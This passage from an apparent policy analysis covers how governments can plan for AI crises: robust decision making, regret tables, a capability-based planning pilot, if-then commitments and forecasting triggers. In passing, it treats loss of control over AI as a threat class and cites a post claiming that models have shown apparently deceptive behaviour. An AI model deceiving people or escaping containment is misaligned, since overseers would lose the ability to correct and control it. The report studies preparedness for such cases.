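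Most of the improvement came from checking and adjusting the plan. The gap between supply and demand served as a *signpost*, an indicator chosen in advance that shows which future is arriving and triggers a review or an action. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) recommends building such adjustments into policies from the start, and gives the example of a safety valve in climate policy that keeps emissions cuts from becoming too expensive.

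RAND did not estimate how likely each future was, so the 120 failures do not mean that the original plan had a 60 per cent chance of failing. The improvement also depends on the agency making the corrections. AI policy would need much more frequent checks. A government that reviewed its policy in 2021 and again in 2026 would have missed everything from ChatGPT to GLM-5.3. Analysts also have better models of how rain reaches an aquifer than of how licensing affects cyberattacks.

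Even with a weaker model, RDM can show which assumption a dispute depends on. In 2007 the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury had concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that Congress would not compensate uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that with almost any level of compensation above zero, the guarantee would save taxpayers money. Congress renewed it, though not necessarily because of the analysis. An estimate of what hospital repairs would save the Treasury could contain a similar assumption, that the government would leave hospitals to pay for the damage themselves.

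### Regret in three futures

An example with invented numbers shows how a robust choice works. A government can license AI developers, pay for resilience such as hospital repairs, or do both on a smaller scale. The table shows the total loss in each future in billions of pounds, including the cost of the policy.

| Policy | Concentrated AI | Rapid spread | Slow progress | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
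| Licensing only | 10 | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Resilience only | 40 | 30 | 25 | 30 |
| Smaller mix of both | 20 | 40 | 15 | 10 |

*Regret* is the difference between a policy's loss and the smallest loss that any of the policies would have produced in the same future. If policy $i$ loses $\ell_{ij}$ in future $j$, its regret is

$$r_{ij} = \ell_{ij} - \min_k \ell_{kj}$$

If AI spreads rapidly, for example, licensing loses 80 and resilience loses 30, so licensing has a regret of 50. The *minimax regret* rule selects the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Here it selects the mix, which never loses more than 10 beyond what the best policy for that scenario would lose.

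The rule ignores how likely each future is, and this can be a mistake. Suppose slow progress is impossible and rapid spread has probability $p$. The expected loss is then $10 + 70p$ for licensing, $20 + 20p$ for the mix and $40 - 10p$ for resilience. Of the three, licensing has the lowest expected loss if $p$ is below 20 per cent, resilience if it is above about 67 per cent, and the mix in between. The minister therefore needs a good reason to place the probability in one of these ranges, not an exact forecast. Open-weight models have stayed within months of the frontier in cyber skills, so a probability below 20 per cent would be hard to defend for that capability.

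Another weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the result. Suppose someone proposes relying entirely on free open-weight models to defend hospitals. This would lose only 5 if AI spread rapidly, but 70 if it stayed concentrated and 60 if progress were slow. Its maximum regret is 60, so it is a poor choice. But including it lowers the smallest possible loss under rapid spread from 30 to 5, which raises the maximum regret of the mix to 35. The maximum regret of resilience stays at 30, which is now the lowest.

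RDM analysts often avoid this by counting the futures in which a policy does well enough. If any loss above 40 is unacceptable, resilience and the mix pass in all three futures, while licensing fails in one. This count doesn't depend on which other policies are in the table, but somebody has to choose the limit.

### Lessons from influenza and terrorism

A policy can look robust because planners left out the futures in which it would fail. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from earlier government planning.

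An influenza pandemic was at the top of the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people spreading a disease without symptoms, as happened with COVID-19. The UK was right to treat a pandemic as a serious danger, but it made a mistake in planning around one kind, because isolating people who feel ill achieves much less when people who feel well are also infectious.

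The US government used 15 National Planning Scenarios to work out what it needed to be able to do in an emergency. Twelve of them were about terrorism, so a tool that was useful only against terrorists could have looked useful in 80 per cent of futures. The scenarios dated from the mid-2000s and kept influencing the government's list of the capabilities it needed long after the threats had changed.

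A set of AI scenarios would be skewed in the same way if most of them, like *AI 2027*, depended on spies stealing model weights.

### A pilot for AI crises

Capability-based planning starts with what a government must be able to do in a crisis, whichever crisis occurs. "Capability" here means an ability of the government, such as cutting off a dangerous AI system that is already in use. In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues published a pilot applying this approach to AI.

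The researchers chose four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each class they picked three axes with two positions each. The axes for cyberattacks are whether somebody intends the harm, whether few or many people have access to the AI system, and whether a person has to approve the crucial action. Three axes give $2^3 = 8$ scenarios per class, or 32 in all, although the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another. When several scenarios fitted the same combination of positions, the researchers took the most severe one. This method lets readers see and dispute the choice of axes, although it doesn't remove bias.

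The researchers listed 65 government capabilities, each combining an action with a target, such as containing an AI model or containing the compute it runs on. For each scenario, they judged whether the government would need the capability, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They also used three-point scales to rate how effective it would be and how much harm it could cause. They then counted how often each capability met various decision rules.

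| Decision rule | A capability counts in a scenario if it is |
|---|---|
| No-regret | needed, at least partly effective, and free of severe side effects |
| Decisive only | able to change the course of the crisis, without severe side effects |
| Do no harm | at least partly effective, at a cost of only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | at least partly effective, with no substitute |
| Worst case | at least partly effective, with no substitute, in an existential scenario |

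Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. The exception was the decisive-only rule, because mobilising institutions was decisive in 4 per cent of scenarios. Containing AI systems already in use was decisive in 32 per cent, the highest share. In some loss-of-control scenarios, the government needed 12 of the 13 capabilities rated so far and had no substitute for any of those 12.

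The team also thought that governments could improvise very few of these capabilities. The gap between what a scenario required and what a government could improvise was 62 per cent for loss of control and 57 per cent for concentration of power. It was smaller for biological attacks (38 per cent) and cyberattacks (36 per cent), where existing institutions can provide more of what is needed.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if the ranking stays stable in a larger study, a government could act before deciding how much risk to accept. But some of that stability comes from the rules, which all require a capability to be at least partly effective. The ranking changed when a rule required more than that. Broad activities such as mobilising institutions are also useful in almost any crisis, so they rank well when scenarios are counted, even if they rarely end a crisis.

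The practical advice is easier to accept because it requires few resources. Mengesha and colleagues want governments to choose a lead institution for each class of crisis and to check their working relationships with AI companies, suppliers and allied regulators. They cite a Chatham House study that found governments built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and COVID-19, rather than beforehand.

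The specific rankings are much less certain. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Covering all 65 in 28 scenarios would take 1,820 sets of ratings, even with one rater each. Only seven scenarios were existential, so the worst-case results depend on very few cases. Weighting every scenario equally does not make the method neutral, because the choice of scenarios then determines the weights. Every scenario fits at least two of the UK's five scenarios for 2030, but most fit Take-Off better than Slow Burn. The list may therefore include more than a government needs if AI progress slows.

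### Who measures and who decides

The pilot covers what a government should be able to do, but not when it should act. With good timing, the minister in the regret example could also start with licensing and switch to resilience if AI begins to spread rapidly. Suppose starting late adds $d$ to the loss of 30 that resilience would have produced from the beginning. The regret is then $d$ under rapid spread and at most 5 in the other futures, so switching beats the mix if $d$ is below 10. But if repairs take 18 months and open-weight models catch up in four to seven, $d$ is likely to be more than 10.

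Switching policies in time requires a good signpost and the means to act on it. Suppose the signpost is an open-weight model that can take over AISI's Zero Energy network. AISI can run the test, but someone also has to decide, by a fixed deadline, what the result means for hospitals. Hospitals then need the money and legal authority to take old systems offline. If Parliament has to grant that authority first, a positive test result will only lead to a debate.

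The same problem affects incident reporting. California requires AI developers to report serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027. Mengesha and colleagues point out that such laws assume the government receiving the report can trace the cause, contain the system and repair the damage.

An *if-then commitment* settles some of these questions in advance. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky, describes the basic form, in which certain safeguards must be in place if an AI model has a certain capability, and the developer delays the model if they are not ready. A later Carnegie Endowment article calls a capability a *tripwire* if it is dangerous enough to justify strong and possibly costly safeguards.

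In Karnofsky's main example, the tripwire is a model that gives a malicious novice a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The novice might have $50,000 and six months. The developer must then reliably prevent users from getting this help and make it very unlikely that terrorists could steal the model's weights. If it cannot, it should not release the model or even store it.

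People who disagree about the speed of AI progress can both support an if-then commitment. Those who expect the triggering capability soon also expect the safeguards soon, while those who doubt it will ever arrive expect the commitment to require little more than testing. Painter, who directs policy at METR, also values these commitments as a roadmap that helps companies' safety and security work keep up with their models (*Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, 2025).

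It is difficult to tell whether a model has crossed the tripwire, because researchers cannot let volunteers build a real weapon. They can give novices similar laboratory tasks with a harmless microbe, but this is slow and expensive. Most tests are much easier than the real task, such as answering questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the tripwire, but passing does not show that a model has crossed it. The easy tests therefore become less informative as models improve, which is also when the decision becomes more urgent.

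The primer proposes acting when tests suggest that the tripwire is close. At the pace AISI measured, a cyber defence that takes 18 months needs to be triggered when AI can complete tasks a fifth to an eighth as long as the dangerous length. A trigger that low will produce more false alarms, so the first measures should be cheap, such as listing old hospital servers, and expensive ones should wait until the evidence is stronger.

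Enforcement is weaker still. The Carnegie Endowment primer suggests letting companies out of voluntary commitments when a competitor without them is close to building a more capable model. Mengesha and colleagues report that Anthropic's February 2026 policy makes any slowdown depend on whether its rivals take verifiable measures. Such conditions are understandable for one company, but they make the commitment weakest when competition is closest. According to the primer, voluntary promises are likely to be insufficient, and regulation should follow, probably with international coordination.

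### How close RAND's triggers are

RAND's review of AI forecasting proposes reassessing plans that assume slow progress if an AI system can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or if AI substantially automates more than 50 per cent of AI research.

Neither had clearly been reached by the autumn of 2026, but both were getting closer. METR's figure for February was 12 hours. If that length doubles every four months, models would reach tasks of 80 hours, or two working weeks, in about January 2027, and if it doubles every seven months, in about September 2027. But METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Unless somebody builds a longer test, a model could reach RAND's trigger and nobody could confirm it.

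Anthropic reported in September that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. That is about halfway to the research automation trigger. However, Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, people still supervised it, and the figure covers only one company. "Led" may also mean something different from RAND's "substantially automated". The figure is a good reason to start a review, but it is too uncertain to justify a burdensome restriction by itself.

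### When people dispute the threshold

Sarma and colleagues warn against using their indicators to trigger responses automatically. AI systems have already passed professional exams and beaten tests designed to last for years, but no single milestone has changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people argue about what it means to cross them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody could foresee. Sarma and colleagues see indicators mainly as a way to organise regular assessments.

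The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* draws the opposite lesson. It imagines commitments that people might have written in 2020, such as pausing AI development if models showed apparently deceptive behaviour. It argues that companies should pause because models have now met or nearly met these conditions. This shows how easily expectations shift when nobody writes down a threshold beforehand. But someone choosing thresholds in hindsight can pick ones that models have crossed, and a sceptic could pick ones that models have not.

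Agreeing on a threshold in advance helps but doesn't end disagreement. Mengesha and colleagues report that companies' published thresholds differ substantially and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. They add that in climate negotiations, uncertainty about where a threshold lies can stop countries from acting together.

A government can reduce this problem by making the review automatic but letting officials choose the response. For example, if two independent tests put an open-weight model above the threshold, a named panel could have 30 days to recommend action. Cheap, temporary precautions could start immediately and end after 90 days unless the minister renewed them. A developer could challenge the tests, but that would not delay the first precautions. This also answers most of Sarma and colleagues' objection, because officials would commit in advance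 to making a decision, not to a particular restriction.

### Plans that nobody uses

Some preparations will prove unnecessary. A backup system that is never attacked may still have been worth buying, just as fire insurance can be worth its price in a year without a fire. But this argument can be used to justify almost any spending if the imagined disaster is bad enough. Sarma and colleagues also stress the less visible harms of excessive caution, such as rules that favour large companies or prevent useful research.

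One recommendation is to start with investments that are useful whether advanced AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI models. Hospital backups are also useful on either timeline, because hospitals lose their systems in floods and ordinary ransomware attacks too. Strict safety rules that make sense only if AI advances quickly should state that assumption and have a date for review.

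Timing also depends on the kind of policy. Governments should adopt security measures in response to what models can do in tests, before the models are in wide use. They can wait for signs of job losses to start helping displaced workers, but they have to prepare the programmes and money beforehand, which can take years.

A plan may also go unused in the crisis it was written for, because officials do not know about it, its contact list is out of date, or nobody has the authority to start it. Regular exercises can reveal these problems beforehand. In 2026 the UK assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities and, for the first time, had a separate team try to find weaknesses in the assessment. The assessment could be a good place to test plans for an AI emergency. But the UK treats AI as a chronic risk, not as a possible cause of a sudden crisis, and Mengesha and colleagues found no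 public body responsible for working out what the whole government would need in an AI emergency.
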